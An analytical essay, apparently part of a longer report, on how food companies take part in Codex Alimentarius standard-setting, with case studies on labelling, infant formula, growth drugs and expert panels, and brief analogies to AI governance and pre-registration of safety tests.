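A new standard usually begins when a government or a committee proposes it. In the procedure that the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex texts* describes, the proposer writes a discussion paper on what the text should achieve and a project document with a timetable. The Executive Committee, a small group that acts between the Commission's yearly sessions, then recommends whether to go ahead. Eight steps follow:

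1. The Commission approves the work.
2. The Codex secretariat arranges a first draft, often through a working group.
3. Governments and observers comment on the draft.
4. The responsible committee discusses the comments and revises the text.
5. The Commission considers the revised draft.
6. Governments and observers comment a second time.
7. The committee revises the text again.
8. The Commission adopts it as a Codex standard.

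Work on a Codex standard should normally take no more than five years. The Commission can skip steps 6 and 7, a shortcut that delegates call "step 5/8", according to Leprêtre, who writes for a food-law firm's blog. Anyone who missed the first round of comments then has only one more chance to comment before adoption. The Turkish Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry notes that governments and international organisations may comment on how a standard would affect their economic interests, as well as on health.

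Under FAO and WHO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission Procedural Manual* (2023), the Commission decides by a majority of the votes cast. On subjects where the European Union has the power to act, it can vote in place of its member states, casting one vote for each member state present. Any government can demand a roll call, which puts each vote on record.

In practice, chairs look for consensus and call a vote only if they fail to find it. Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Codex Alimentarius* reports that in July 2026 the Commission adopted all the standards before it unchanged, though some governments recorded reservations. The Commission held a secret ballot only to choose the country that would host the fish committee.

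*Why would international administrative activity be any less legitimate?*, a study of Codex, reports that very little remains to discuss by the time a standard reaches the Commission, because the committees have already dealt with the controversial points. A company that wants to affect a standard therefore needs to influence the committee, or the group that writes the committee's first draft.

### Why a voluntary text matters

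Nobody can enforce a Codex text until a government writes it into national law. But these texts became more important in 1995, when the new World Trade Organization (WTO) made them a benchmark. According to the Institute of Food Technologists (IFT), the WTO agreement on food safety measures requires members to base those measures on Codex standards, and the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade also refers to Codex texts. A country may still set a stricter limit, but it may have to justify that limit scientifically if an exporting country complains.

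While governments were still negotiating these rules, Avery (1993) described their likely consequences in *Diet for a Corporate Planet*. A country that lost such a case might have to compensate the exporting country or accept retaliation against its own trade. Companies could also concentrate their lobbying on one international body instead of fighting national rules country by country.

Codex limits mostly put pressure on countries with stricter rules. Suppose Codex allows 5 milligrams of an additive per kilogram of food, one country allows 2 and another allows 10. A manufacturer whose product contains 4 milligrams cannot sell it in the first country, so the manufacturer's government has a reason to complain. The second country's rule keeps out no product that meets the Codex limit, so exporters have no reason to challenge it. A generous Codex limit can therefore help a company in countries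 that have already rejected its case for a looser rule. A strict one can still do a lot of good, because many poorer countries copy Codex standards word for word into their own law.

### Five ways in

Companies take part most visibly through trade associations with observer status. The formula makers' association, International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), consists of 22 other associations, most of them national. Silva, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation*, found that Nestlé belonged to all 22, Abbott to 19, Danone to 17 and Mead Johnson to 13. Competing companies thus speak at Codex through one observer. When an American trade association for food supplements became an observer, its president called this an important step towards global standards based on science (statement reprinted in the Natural Products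 Association's *Codex Alimentarius*).

Other company staff sit in national delegations. Silva and colleagues found Danone staff in the French, Dutch, Thai and Chinese delegations, and Nestlé staff in the Swiss, German, Kenyan, New Zealand and Australian ones. An adviser may stand in for the country's representative, and may also speak in the full Commission if the chair allows it. Under changes that Leprêtre describes, only the head of a delegation may speak in committees, unless he or she passes that right to a colleague. These rules apply equally to company staff and civil servants. The Commission can also elect an adviser as its chair if the head of the adviser's delegation agrees.

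Governments use this freedom in different ways. In 1991 a British minister told Parliament that officials led the country's delegations and invited industry or consumer organisations to join as advisers where appropriate (Hansard, 1991). USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 33rd Session* (2023) lists five officials and one adviser from outside government at a meeting on Codex's own procedures. By contrast, from 2009 to 2019 private interests made up an average of about 30% of the US delegation to the committee that writes infant food standards.

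Electronic working groups, which work on drafts between committee meetings, let companies' representatives take part without travelling. The Codex Alimentarius Commission describes them as a widely used tool, open to governments and observers who might not attend the meetings. They are valuable to a company because the committee usually starts from the group's text. If nobody objects to a suggestion in the first draft, the company may never have to defend it.

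Observers can also comment in writing, but few do. Silva and colleagues studied the revision of the standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for children aged six months to three years. Of the 67 observer organisations that attended between 2009 and 2019, only 11 sent written comments on the revision. The paper describes all 11 as representing parts of the industry but names only nine. Another study of the same committee, by researchers at Deakin University in Australia and colleagues abroad with funding from the WHO, quotes submissions from two public health groups, Helen Keller International and the International Baby Food Action Network.

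Companies also supply data to Codex's scientific panels. A representative of Europe's pesticide manufacturers told Avery that industry provided almost all the data used by the panel on pesticide residues.

The public can trace some of these routes much more easily than others.

| Route | What a company can do | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Observer association | Speak when invited, submit papers | Names on the participant list, papers, and speeches if the session is webcast |
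| National delegation | Advise the government, and sometimes speak or vote for it | Names and usually employers, but not the advice |
| Electronic working group | Suggest wording for early drafts | The subject, the lead countries and the deadlines |
| Written comments | Argue for changes | The comments, on the Codex website |
| Data for scientific panels | Supply studies | The panel's report |

The public notice for one working group, the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Revision of Section 3.5 (Guidelines on physical working groups) and Section 3.6*, lists the United States as leader and Panama and Spain as co-hosts, but does not show who suggested which wording.

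Participant lists depend on the information people give. At one meeting, the list gave no employer for 11 of the 21 members of Vietnam's delegation. The Deakin researchers searched for the 11 online and found that five worked in industry, which brought the delegation's industry members to 12. They could not identify five others.

Company influence is hardest to trace at home, when each government decides its position before a Codex meeting. Silva and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot see which interests win in these discussions. Some governments open part of the process. For example, the U.S. Codex Office's *International Standard-Setting Activities* (2026) invites public comments on standards under consideration. But a company's comments show only the arguments it is willing to make in public.

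### Who attended

*Cracking the Codex*, a 1993 report by Avery, Martine Drake and Tim Lang for Britain's National Food Alliance, counted the participants in every Codex committee that met between 1989 and 1991. Industry sent 660 people, or 26% of all participants, and 445 of them sat in national delegations. Of the delegation members who did not work for a government, 81% came from industry and 1% from public interest groups.

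Industry's share was higher in committees on controversial subjects, reaching 41% in the committee on food additives and contaminants and 47% in the one on nutrition. At two meetings on pesticide residues, a third of the 387 participants came from industry and three people came from public interest groups. Nestlé placed 30 people in national delegations, while only 22 of the 105 participating countries sent more than 30 representatives.

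This count is old, and it came from campaigners, though 47 public interest groups endorsed it. Codex has also grown since then. The Commission's 1991 session drew 351 participants, including observers from 25 international organisations (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 1991). The July 2026 session drew about 600 delegates and 46 observer organisations.

The two later studies covered only the nutrition committee, which writes the standards for infant foods. Silva and colleagues used the participant lists of its 11 sessions from 2009 to 2019. On average, 123 of 294 participants (42%) represented private interests, not far below the 47% of two decades earlier. The share was between 37% and 44% every year. Of the 67 observer organisations, 40 were business associations and three were consumer groups. Another four defended the rights of particular groups, such as breastfeeding mothers.

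The Deakin researchers studied the meetings from 2015 to 2019 and separated health ministries from other parts of government. The table shows the average make-up across all national delegations.

| Delegates' employer | Average number per meeting | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries other than health | 82 | 37% |
| Food industry | 63 | 29% |
| Health ministries | 48 | 22% |
| Others, such as universities and law firms | 25 | 11% |
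| Civil society | 2 | 1% |

An average of 68 delegations attended the committee that decides what baby food may contain, and health ministries sent fewer than one person per delegation. About 30 of the delegations came from high-income countries and fewer than five from low-income ones. Industry made up 71% of observers and non-industry NGOs 14%.

Together the two studies give a rough split of industry participants between observers and members of national delegations. In 2018 Silva and colleagues counted 164 participants from industry, and the Deakin researchers counted 99 industry observers, which leaves about 65, or 40%, in national delegations. A cap on industry observers would not affect those delegates, and some of the observers might move into delegations.

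### What a head count can show

Some published figures can make private-sector participation look greater than it was. Silva and colleagues report that private interests made up 100% of Sudan's delegation on average, but their average leaves out years in which a country sent nobody from the private sector. Sudan attended ten sessions and sent an entirely private-sector delegation to one of them, so its average across all ten is 10%. Austria's average falls from 50% to 5% when the omitted years are included. The paper's finding that the private sector was present in 81% of the most regular delegations means that 30 of 37 had a private-sector member in at least one of eleven sessions.

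The Deakin study reports that 74 countries sent delegations in which industry held at least half the places. The figure probably counts a country once for each year it did so, because an average meeting had only 68 delegations.

Sorting people into categories also requires judgement. Silva and colleagues list the American Oil Chemists' Society as a scientific association in one part of their paper and as a representative of industry in another. They classify IFT as a business association, though its members might call it a scientific society. Their "public interest" category includes trade and agriculture ministries, which may care more about exports than infants' health. It also includes scientific bodies whose funding the researchers could not trace, so the 42% for private interests may be too low.

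Even an accurate count of company employees does not measure how many votes they could influence. Sixty employees spread over sixty delegations can reach far more governments than sixty in ten delegations, although their share of the room is the same. Some seats may also give companies less influence than they appear to. Private interests filled about two-thirds of the French delegation's places on average over the eleven sessions, but none of the EU's. On subjects where the EU holds the right to vote, the Codex Commission considers only the EU's position when making a decision. French company staff would then have to influence the result indirectly, for example by persuading officials in Brussels.

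The Deakin data allow a better test, which is to compare the positions of delegations with and without industry members. One dispute concerned cross-promotion, in which a company gives follow-up formula nearly the same name and packaging as its infant formula, so that advertising one also advertises the other. The researchers sorted governments by whether their arguments served public health or commercial interests. Among the delegations they classified, 15 of the 21 with at least one industry member made commercial arguments, compared with eight of the 20 with none.

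This difference is consistent with industry members influencing their delegations, but it has other possible explanations. A country that exports formula has its own reasons to oppose marketing limits and also has companies that want to join its delegation. The numbers are small, and the researchers had to judge which arguments counted as commercial. There were also exceptions. Norway and Switzerland had industry members and argued for public health, while Cuba and South Africa had none and argued against the limits.

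The counts still show how much access companies have and how rarely anyone at the meetings is paid to argue against them. They don't show whether that access changed the standards, which would require comparing drafts with final texts.

### The defence that only governments decide

Codex and the companies respond to these counts by pointing out that governments make the decisions. A Nestlé spokesperson told Avery that only governments can be members of Codex and that it was "perfectly logical" for them to ask the largest food company for expert help. Marvin Norcross, a US delegate, said that many scientists on American delegations were there for their expertise and "just happen to be from industry". The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Codex Observers* argues that Codex would have little authority if it did not welcome observers' contributions. Asked about a recent review of more than 500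 food additive rules, an interviewee in AgroSpectrum Asia said that the decision to carry it out "was taken by Members".

This defence is correct about the formal rules, and a government can ignore its industry advisers or leave them out of its delegation. It is most convincing for governments whose own food scientists can check what a company tells them. A small ministry may have none, and if a company's employee is its only source of information, that employee's advice may settle the country's position, much as the lone lab in the earlier example decided the outcome without a vote.

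Critics reply that delegations blur the line between advising a government and speaking for it. In at least four delegations in the Deakin study, the only delegate worked for the food industry. Some participants have also changed roles, including one who represented a Russian employers' union in 2016 and the Russian government from 2017 to 2019. People from ISDI, the formula makers' association, sat in New Zealand's delegation in 2018 and 2019, when ISDI also attended as an observer.

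Codex has recently clarified its rules for observers. According to USDA, a 2023 meeting reaffirmed that a non-governmental organisation's representatives may represent only that organisation. The 2026 edition of the procedural manual confirms that a clause on double representation covers all non-governmental observers, whatever their status with the FAO or the WHO. The rules cover only observers, so they do not apply to an association's employee who joins a national delegation.

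The critics Avery interviewed did not want to expel companies. Melanie Miller, who had represented consumer organisations at Codex, said that campaigners accepted the need for some industry expertise but objected to the "gross imbalance" between industry and public interest groups. The imbalance is partly financial, since a large company can afford far more trips to meetings than a consumer group or a poor country's health ministry.

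Governments could make it clearer whether a delegation was speaking for its government or for a company by publishing the instructions they give their delegates and any industry advice they relied on. Adding more consumer delegates would not show this. Where a government's only delegate works for a food company, the instructions would show how much the government had left that person to decide.

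## Whether company participation changed Codex standards

Companies do not always get the position they want, even from delegations where they hold most of the places. Switzerland supported a ban on cross-promotion although private interests filled an average of 59% of its places in the nutrition committee between 2009 and 2019, according to Silva and colleagues.

A better test is to compare the adopted text with what companies asked for. A match does not prove influence, because governments often wanted the same wording for their own reasons. But if the text goes against companies' requests, they did not control the result. Researchers have published enough detail to make this comparison for two Codex texts, one on nutrition labels and one on follow-up formula.

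### Front-of-pack nutrition labels

A front-of-pack label sums up a food's nutritional value in symbols or a few words. Chile uses warnings that a food is "high in" an unhealthy nutrient, for example, and Britain uses traffic-light colours. Codex took up the subject in 2016 and adopted guidelines in 2021.

Companies cared about the wording because of the WTO. *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling* (Shats, Berasi and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost every proposal for a mandatory label using symbols or colours had drawn complaints in a WTO committee. Critics often asked whether the label was consistent with Codex standards. None had become a formal dispute by 2025, but answering them takes governments a lot of staff time.

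*Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* counted participants at the labelling committee's five meetings between 2016 and 2023, the last held after the guidelines were complete. Of the 61 countries at an average meeting, 47.9% were high-income and 4.9% low-income. Ministries other than health supplied 59.8% of national delegates, industry 16.1%, health ministries 13.5% and civil society 0.9%. Industry's share was well below the 29% in the nutrition committee. The study puts industry's share of observers at 63.1% in its results and 84.2% in its abstract, but by either figure industry outnumbered civil society by about seven to one.

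Industry associations wanted labels to show a food's good points as well as its bad ones. The Institute of Food Technologists asked for "constructive nutritional help, not warnings", and Costa Rica and Paraguay wanted to emphasise positive features such as low salt. Consumer groups replied that this could make unhealthy products look healthy, as when a sugary cereal advertises its added vitamins. They also doubted that companies would voluntarily use labels that discouraged people from buying their products. Twelve countries wanted the guidelines to cover warnings, and 14, counting the EU, did not.

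Companies and their allies lost on three important points:

- The EU and its member states proposed that labels should be "objective and non-discriminatory", as dairy and food industry associations had also asked. Opponents of warnings could have used this phrase against any label that singled out sugary foods. The committee rejected it, partly because a nutrition label is supposed to discriminate between foods.
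- Industry preferred voluntary labels, but the adopted text allows governments to make them mandatory.
- Earlier drafts called for governments to develop labels in "collaboration" with interested parties, including companies. The committee changed this to "consultation" and added that governments should lead. The chair explained that the new wording recognised governments' freedom to guard against conflicts of interest.

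Health groups did not get everything they wanted either. The guidelines do not recommend warnings over other labels or explicitly mention conflicts of interest, both of which some observers had wanted. They also leave room for labels that highlight beneficial nutrients.

It is harder to tell whether industry won on other clauses. The committee excluded infant formula and follow-up formula from the guidelines. Both industry and its critics had opposed labels on formula. The formula makers' association, ISDI, argued that labels would discriminate against special dietary foods, while the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), which campaigns against the marketing of formula, feared that companies would use favourable labels as advertising. Both sides also had reasons to want broad guidelines. The International Dairy Federation asked the committee to keep the principles "high level",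 and health groups wanted governments to be free to try new kinds of label.

*Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* concludes that rich countries, non-health ministries and corporations had disproportionate influence on the guidelines, but Shats and colleagues call the outcome an important victory for public health and credit better coordination among health and consumer advocates. Their conclusion is better supported, because they follow disputed clauses through the final negotiations, whereas the other study acknowledges that the link between its findings and the final text may seem unclear. However, Shats and colleagues are not neutral, since Shats works for UNICEF, which argued for the health side in the negotiations, and two of the three co-authors had earlier urged health groups to take part.

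### Follow-up formula

New Zealand proposed revising the 1987 standard for follow-up formula in 2010, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted the new text in November 2023. The table compares some positions described in *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* with the adopted text, *Standard for Follow-up Formula for Older Infants and Product for Young Children* (2023). Older infants are 6 to 12 months old, and young children are 1 to 3 years old. All amounts are per 100 kilocalories.

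| Subject | Industry positions | Health positions | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum protein | Formula makers: 1.65 g; dairy producers: more | No lower minimum | 1.8 g, with an exception for some formula for older infants |
| Maximum protein, older infants | Dairy producers: a higher limit | A lower limit | 3.0 g |
| Maximum carbohydrate, young children | 14 g | A lower limit | 12.5 g, or up to 14 g in some products if authorities allow it |
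| Sugars other than lactose, young children | No ban on sucrose and fructose | About 1.25 g | 2.5 g, or 1.25 g if authorities choose; sucrose and fructose "should not be added" |
| Cross-promotion | Leave the term out | Ban the practice by name | Term left out, but labels for older infants must not refer to the other formulas |
| WHO policies | No reference | Refer to them | Preamble mentions them as guidance |

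The companies disagreed about protein. The old standard required between 3.0 and 5.5 grams, which scientists had since found too high, so the old minimum became the new maximum for older infants. Dairy producers, who sell milk protein, argued for more of it, while ISDI wanted a general minimum of 1.65 grams. ISDI did not get that, but the standard accepts a minimum between 1.6 and 1.8 grams for some milk-based products. ISDI also wanted to replace the requirement for clinical evaluation with the looser phrase "scientifically substantiated", but the committee kept a requirement for clinical evidence, which a national or regional authority must assess.

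The 14-gram carbohydrate limit came from an international expert group whose report received funding from Nestlé, Danone, Mead Johnson, Abbott and other formula companies. Six countries and one industry observer cited the report to support that limit. The committee set a lower general limit but let national authorities allow 14 grams in products with less than 3.0 grams of protein. The public record therefore links company funding to a clause in the standard, but it does not show whether the governments would have taken the same position without the report.

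The companies' allies got the broad term "cross-promotion" removed, but health advocates kept much of its effect. The committee had introduced a ban on cross-promotion, but the United States objected that Codex had no definition of the term, and the labelling committee raised the same problem in 2019. Australia proposed alternative wording, and eleven delegations that had supported the ban, including Switzerland, Kenya and Mali, agreed to drop the term "in the spirit of compromise". The new wording still stops companies from using numbers, text or images on a tin for older infants to refer to their other formulas. It also requires colours and images that let buyers tell the products apart. However, it does not mention shared brand names, which WHO's definition of cross-promotion covers.

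Codex Alimentarius Commission (2023) records unanimous support for adopting the standard, along with several reservations. The United States, Panama and Costa Rica objected to parts of the preamble, which refers to WHO policies and to the WHO code on marketing breast-milk substitutes. The EU, Norway and Switzerland objected that the vitamin A limit for young children was high enough for the children to exceed the safe daily intake. If they are right, the limit is a technical flaw, but nothing in the record attributes it to companies.

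Both sides claimed some success. BSNA, a British association of specialist nutrition manufacturers, welcomed the standard in *Codex 2023* (2023), and NutraIngredients' *Codex sets global standards for child formula* (2024) reports that an industry body asked the EU to adopt it. IBFAN attacked the standard in *Codex green-lights wasteful, sweetened, Ultra-Processed drinks for older babies* (2023), but wrote in *Global Trade* (2025) that Codex standards on baby foods had improved largely because of its own advocacy.

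The companies may have gained most from the existence of a standard. WHO has long maintained that follow-up formula is unnecessary. An observer at the 2023 session argued that the standard would help expand the market for it, but accepted that a growing market needed rules on content and labels. Codex had adopted a standard in 1987, so rejecting the revision would have left the old text, with its higher protein levels, in force.

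The new wording is already affecting national rules. The Philippine Food and Drug Administration drafted a circular that would make the Codex text a technical regulation. FSANZ's *Supporting Document 1* (2026) considers whether Australia and New Zealand should align their rules on formula for young children with the Codex text.

### Close votes on growth drugs

Codex has repeatedly had to vote on drugs that make livestock grow faster. In 1995 the Commission voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, to adopt standards for five growth hormones used in cattle. The United States and Canada then relied on these standards in their WTO challenge to the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef.

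The vote on ractopamine, which adds muscle to cattle and pigs, was even closer. An FAO/WHO expert panel had recommended limits on how much of the drug could remain in meat. According to Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork*, the proposal had been stuck at the last step before adoption since 2008. In July 2012 Ghana called for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. USDA (2012) reports that members voted 92 to 41 to hold a secret ballot, 68 to 64 to proceed to a vote on adoption, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* confirms the final count and adds that seven members abstained. If one supporter had voted against the limits, the vote would have been tied and the limits would have failed.

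Exporting governments worked to get the ractopamine limits adopted. The Canadian government said it had "worked diligently with key Codex members" and expected new opportunities for its beef and pork producers, according to Perishable News' *Harper Government Welcomes New International Standards On Ractopamine* (2012). The US also argued the case through diplomatic channels. The American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents US interests there, said in a paper that the expert panel saw no reason to change its recommendations. However, the panel had noted that a separate limit for lung might be necessary if people in China ate a lot of it.

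Companies also stood to gain. The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012) quotes the American meat industry welcoming the decision, and Agri-Pulse's *Codex approves prescribed ractopamine levels in beef and pork* quotes the feed industry. Their approval does not prove that companies caused the decision. Meat exporters and their governments wanted the same outcome, so their positions do not show which of them led. The secret ballot also prevents the test researchers applied to follow-up formula, because nobody can check whether delegations with industry members voted differently from the others.

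The opponents had commercial interests too. The Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012) lists other European countries, China, India and Russia among those opposed. Since 1996, the EU had banned growth promoters and imports of meat from animals treated with them. A Codex limit made it easier for exporters to challenge such bans, and European farmers who could not use the drug would have had to compete with farmers who could.

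In 2022 the Commission faced the same dispute over zilpaterol, another growth drug for cattle. It voted to advance the limits but refused to skip the remaining steps, according to the University of Reading (2022). It adopted them a year later by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions. According to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023), the chair had consulted about 90 members and found no further concerns about the science. Britain suggested a footnote that might have made it easier for countries to opt out, and the EU wanted to hold the limits at the last step without adopting them, but neither proposal won consensus.

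The experts had estimated how much of the drug people could safely eat. Their estimate could not settle whether farmers should give animals drugs to make them grow faster, or whether a country may refuse the meat because its consumers dislike the practice. Many opponents in the 2023 vote were objecting on grounds that the science did not address, although USDA presents the vote as a defence of science.

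### Standards that caused little dispute

Votes and long disputes are a small part of Codex's work. At its 2023 session, the Commission adopted everything except the zilpaterol limits by consensus. This included more than 400 provisions on food additives, 426 limits on pesticide residues, limits on lead in foods for infants and young children, and hygiene guidance, including advice on choosing safe water for each stage of food production (FAO, 2023). In July 2026 it adopted methods of analysis, sampling plans and new guidance on controlling *Salmonella* and *Listeria*, according to Tomorrow's Food and Feed.

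Company knowledge is probably most useful for texts like these. Plant engineers know which washing step removes bacteria without ruining the product, and company chemists know which test is reliable on cheese but not on oil. The evidence that companies contributed such knowledge is clearest for pesticides. If manufacturers still supply almost all the data on residues, as they told Avery they did in the early 1990s, the expert panel could have recommended few of the 426 limits without company studies. For hygiene codes and test methods, published reports do not show which details came from companies.

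A standard that suits large companies may be hard for others to use. In 2026 Thailand expressed concern about new rules on precautionary allergen labels, such as "may contain nuts". It argued that relying only on a fixed dose might be impractical for small businesses, and that the available tests were mostly proprietary and not widely accessible. A multinational with its own laboratory would have much less trouble following such rules.

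There is no well-documented case of a company's own data leading Codex to tighten a limit. The closest example is the sugar rule for follow-up formula. The International Dairy Federation supported limiting sugars other than lactose to 10% of carbohydrates, citing published research, not its own data, that linked refined sugar to diabetes and heart disease. Lactose is the natural sugar in milk, so a strict limit on other sugars also suited dairy producers. This fits Stigler's point that an industry may want rules that hold back substitutes. However, the study also lists the federation among observers who opposed some restrictions on sweet-tasting additives. The committee set the general limit at 20% but allowed countries to choose 10%.

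Governments that use Codex texts are mostly satisfied with them. Food Safety News' *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve* reports on a 2024 survey that 134 members answered, 71% of the total. More than 80% said the texts mostly or completely met their main needs for food safety and quality. Low- and middle-income countries use the texts more, often as a main reference when writing rules, while rich countries tend to consult them selectively. Respondents also named obstacles, including technical complexity and a lack of local capacity.

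These answers suggest that most Codex standards are workable, which is one part of technical quality. They do not show how much companies contributed to that, and the governments that answered the survey had helped write the standards. Mistakes in the standards are also more serious for poorer countries because they rely on Codex, although few of the poorest attend its meetings.

### Measurement and values

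Codex members agree more easily about how to measure a contaminant or clean a factory than about whether to warn shoppers, restrict advertising or accept growth drugs. The stakes also matter, since a new sampling plan may change a laboratory's routine, while a warning label can reduce sales of thousands of products. On the more contested questions, companies and exporting governments often took the same side, winning some disputes and losing others.

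The boundary between the two kinds of question is not always clear, because a correct objection about measurement can also help defeat a rule that a company dislikes for other reasons. The formula standard says that carbohydrates in non-milk products for young children must never be sweeter than lactose. The United States complained that this rule lacked scientific support and objective methods. The complaint was fair, because an inspector can weigh the sucrose in a drink but needs an agreed scale to judge its sweetness. But it also served manufacturers of soy-based drinks, who might want to use sweetness to mask a bitter taste.

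Companies and scientific associations may also care about which body decides. In 2025 the International Union of Food Science and Technology proposed that Codex take the lead on classifying ultra-processed foods, just as WHO was starting its own work. IBFAN reports that the EU and many other members supported WHO instead, so Codex did not take up the proposal. Food exporters may prefer Codex because its mandate also covers trade.

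The evidence that companies caused any of these outcomes is weak. The study on follow-up formula states that it does not establish causality, and it was done without access to meeting minutes or informal conversations. Reports on both texts often describe comments without naming who made them. The researchers also chose the most disputed clauses, so their findings may not apply to the hundreds of provisions that nobody contests.

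Those uncontested provisions could hide more influence than the famous disputes. IBFAN and several health ministries read the drafts on follow-up formula and objected. But if nobody with opposing interests checks a pesticide limit, a company's preferred number could pass without leaving any argument to study. Researchers could test for this by comparing limits that rest only on manufacturers' studies with limits for similar pesticides that independent scientists have also tested. If the limits based only on company data were consistently looser, after allowing for differences in toxicity and use, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than any count of company participants.

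## Seats for independent experts, and the place of safety researchers

Government delegates at Codex adopt pesticide limits that a separate panel of scientists calculates. The scientists hold expert seats in a personal capacity, not for a government or company. When the European Commission (2025) recruited a scientific panel to advise on the EU's AI Act, it said that members may not delegate their responsibilities.

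A company's technical delegate may know just as much as someone in an expert seat, but the employer can tell the delegate what to say and send someone else next time. Suppose a toxicologist at a pesticide company attends a Codex meeting with her industry association. Her role is to argue the industry's case, and nobody expects her to bring up a worrying result. In an expert seat, she would have a duty to report it, even if her employer lost a market as a result. But her employer would still pay her salary, so a body that uses expert seats needs rules about who may hold one and what the holder must reveal.

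### From company studies to a safe intake

Codex relies on two main panels for chemicals in food, both run jointly by FAO and WHO. The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives first met in 1956, and the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues in 1963. They estimate the danger scientifically (risk assessment) and leave governments to decide what to do about it (risk management).

A Codex committee asks for an assessment, the panel's secretariat calls for data, and manufacturers send in their studies, many of them unpublished. The experts look for the highest dose that caused no harm to the animals in the most sensitive relevant study. They usually divide that dose by 100, because people may be more sensitive than animals and some people may be more sensitive than others. This gives the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. If the highest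 harmless dose for rats were 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable intake would be 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 30 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram adult.

For a pesticide, the panel also needs to know how much stays on the crop. Companies supply field trials in which growers spray as the label allows, and the panel proposes a limit based on the residues they find. Suppose the limit for apples is 2 milligrams per kilogram. An adult who eats 300 grams of apples a day takes in at most 0.6 milligrams, 2% of the acceptable intake. The panel adds the residues from other foods and checks the total against the acceptable intake. Because the limit reflects how farmers use the pesticide, a residue slightly above it may still be safe. Governments can adopt the limit, change it or refuse it.

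Companies influence this process mainly through the data. They choose the laboratory and pay for the work, although international test guidelines and record-keeping rules restrict how the studies are done. A company could also run two studies and submit only the more favorable one. Milgrom and Roberts reason that a decision-maker can treat silence as bad news, but this works only if the panel knows that the other study exists. Since March 2021 the European Union has required companies to register safety studies with its food safety agency before starting them, so the agency can ask about any that are missing.

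An AI body could copy this rule. Labs run too many tests to register all of them, but they could register the tests they intend to cite as evidence of safety.

### Glyphosate and aspartame

In March 2015, WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016, shortly before EU governments were due to discuss renewing glyphosate's licence, the pesticide panel concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

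The Guardian then reported that the panel's chair, Alan Boobis, and co-chair, Angelo Moretto, held positions in the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a research organisation that food and chemical companies fund. In 2012 ILSI had received $500,000 from Monsanto, which sold glyphosate as Roundup, and $528,500 from CropLife International, the pesticide makers' association. Boobis replied that his ILSI role was unpaid and that he served as a public sector scientist.

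Defenders of the panel also pointed out that the two bodies had answered different questions. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, including in farm workers who spray it, while the pesticide panel assesses whether the amounts in food are likely to. Both answers could be right, so their disagreement is not evidence of industry influence.

The two bodies also used different evidence. IARC considers only studies that the public can read, while the pesticide panel also uses companies' unpublished ones. In 2019, Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist, compared the genetic damage studies used by IARC and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). IARC relied mostly on published studies, about 70% of which found damage, while the EPA relied mostly on unpublished company studies, about 99% of which found none. This may show that companies select favourable studies, but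 many of the published studies tested commercial mixtures rather than pure glyphosate.

Critics of glyphosate had interests too. Benbrook had worked as an expert witness for people suing Monsanto. An adviser to the IARC group, who had no vote on its classification, became a paid consultant to law firms in such cases.

A similar dispute arose over aspartame in July 2023, when IARC classified the sweetener as "possibly carcinogenic" while the additives panel kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A 70-kilogram adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink a day to exceed that limit. The campaign group US Right to Know then reported that at least six of the panel's 13 members had ties to ILSI, which a Coca-Cola executive had founded.

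ILSI denies that it lobbies. The panel's defenders could point out that it had set the same limit in 1981 and that the EU's food safety agency had endorsed it in 2013. This partly supports their case, but regulators often read the same company studies, so their agreement is not fully independent.

Neither case meets the four-step test for capture, because nobody has shown that the experts' ties changed the result. But campaigners and journalists had to bring the ties to public attention, and this damaged trust in findings that may well be correct. In 2006, WHO had barred ILSI from helping to set food and water standards, but the ban applied only to the organisation, so a scientist with a role there could still hold an expert seat.

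### Engineers on the ozone panel

Stricter limits on industry scientists would not always improve an expert panel. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, governments set up a technology panel to find out which uses of these chemicals industry could give up, and how soon. Many members of its committees on refrigeration, foam, fire-fighting, solvents and other uses were engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals.

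Electronics firms, for example, used a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) to wash circuit boards after soldering. Engineers from companies such as AT&T and Northern Telecom worked on replacements, including water-based cleaners, a solvent made from citrus peel, and a soldering method that left nothing to wash off. Northern Telecom reported spending about $1 million to stop using the CFC and saving about $4 million. The panel could then tell governments that users could manage without the CFC. In 1987 governments had agreed only to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 moved the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

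Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the panel worked partly because the engineers and their companies gained from taking part. They learned about alternatives from one another and solved problems that one firm might not have solved alone. Their claims were also easy to check, because a test could show whether a circuit board cleaned with water worked.

Governments had already decided to cut the chemicals, so companies that expected to lose them had a reason to find replacements quickly. Electronics firms, which used the solvent, wanted to stop buying it, while chemical producers such as DuPont wanted to sell substitutes, often at higher prices. In Krishna and Morgan's terms, the panel's experts were not all biased in the same direction.

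These incentives also had drawbacks. Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut them as well. A committee assessing whether a product can replace a CFC may not consider whether the product should exist at all.

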